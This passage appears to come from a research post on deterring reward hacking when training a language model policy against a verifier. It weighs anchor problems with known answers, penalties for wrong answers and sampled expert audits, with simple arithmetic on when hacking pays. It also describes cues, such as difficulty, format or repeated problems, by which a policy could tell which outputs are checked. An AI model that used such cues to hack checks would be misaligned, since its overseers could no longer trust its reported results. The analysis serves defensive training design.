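Developers can remove difficulty as a cue by drawing anchors from the same range of difficulty as the other problems. If 30% of the problems at every level have known answers, a problem's level doesn't indicate whether its answer is known. Topic, length and format have to match as well. If every anchored problem required a number and every unanchored one required a proof, a policy could still learn to tell them apart.

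Matching is expensive when hard answers are scarce, partly because known answers deter hacking less on hard problems. Suppose honest attempts succeed with probability s, the verifier gives 1 to correct and hacked solutions and 0 to everything else, and known answers expose every hack on anchored problems. Honest work then earns s on average and hacking earns 1 − a, so hacking stops paying only when

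a > 1 − s

Developers need to anchor more than 30% of the problems if the policy solves 70% of them, and more than 90% if it solves 10%. In the second case, developers with known answers to 200 hard problems could train on about 220 hard problems in total. The verifier would add only about 20 problems, too few to justify using one.

Penalizing wrong answers considerably lowers the required share of anchored problems. Suppose a wrong answer to an anchored problem scores −3, and the policy can score 0 on any problem by reporting that it found no solution. A policy that does so whenever it has no correct solution still scores s, while hacking scores (1 − a) − 3a. The required share falls to (1 − s)/4, or about 23% when s is 0.1, so 200 known answers would be enough for almost 890 hard problems. But the penalty also applies to honest mistakes, so the policy may learn to give up on problems it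 could have solved.

Developers could instead repeat the few hard problems with known answers more often in training. The policy might then memorise their answers, and it could learn to recognise the repeated problems as the ones with known answers. If these problems are easier than the other hard ones, difficulty would also remain a partial cue within the hard set.

Experts could also grade a random sample of the policy's solutions after it has written them, as Moya and colleagues did with their audits. The policy would have no cue about which solutions will be graded, and the experts would only have to judge solutions, without solving the problems themselves. The main obstacle is the number of solutions. If a run produces 100,000 solutions to hard problems, grading a quarter of them would take 25,000 expert judgements.

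Grading 1% would take 1,000 judgements, and developers could multiply each penalty by 100 to keep the average the same. But a hacked solution would then go unpenalised 99 times out of 100. The standard deviation of the penalty would be about ten times its average, compared with 1.7 times when experts grade a quarter. Moya and colleagues warn that rare audits with large weights give noisy estimates, so a single update may not discourage hacking at all.
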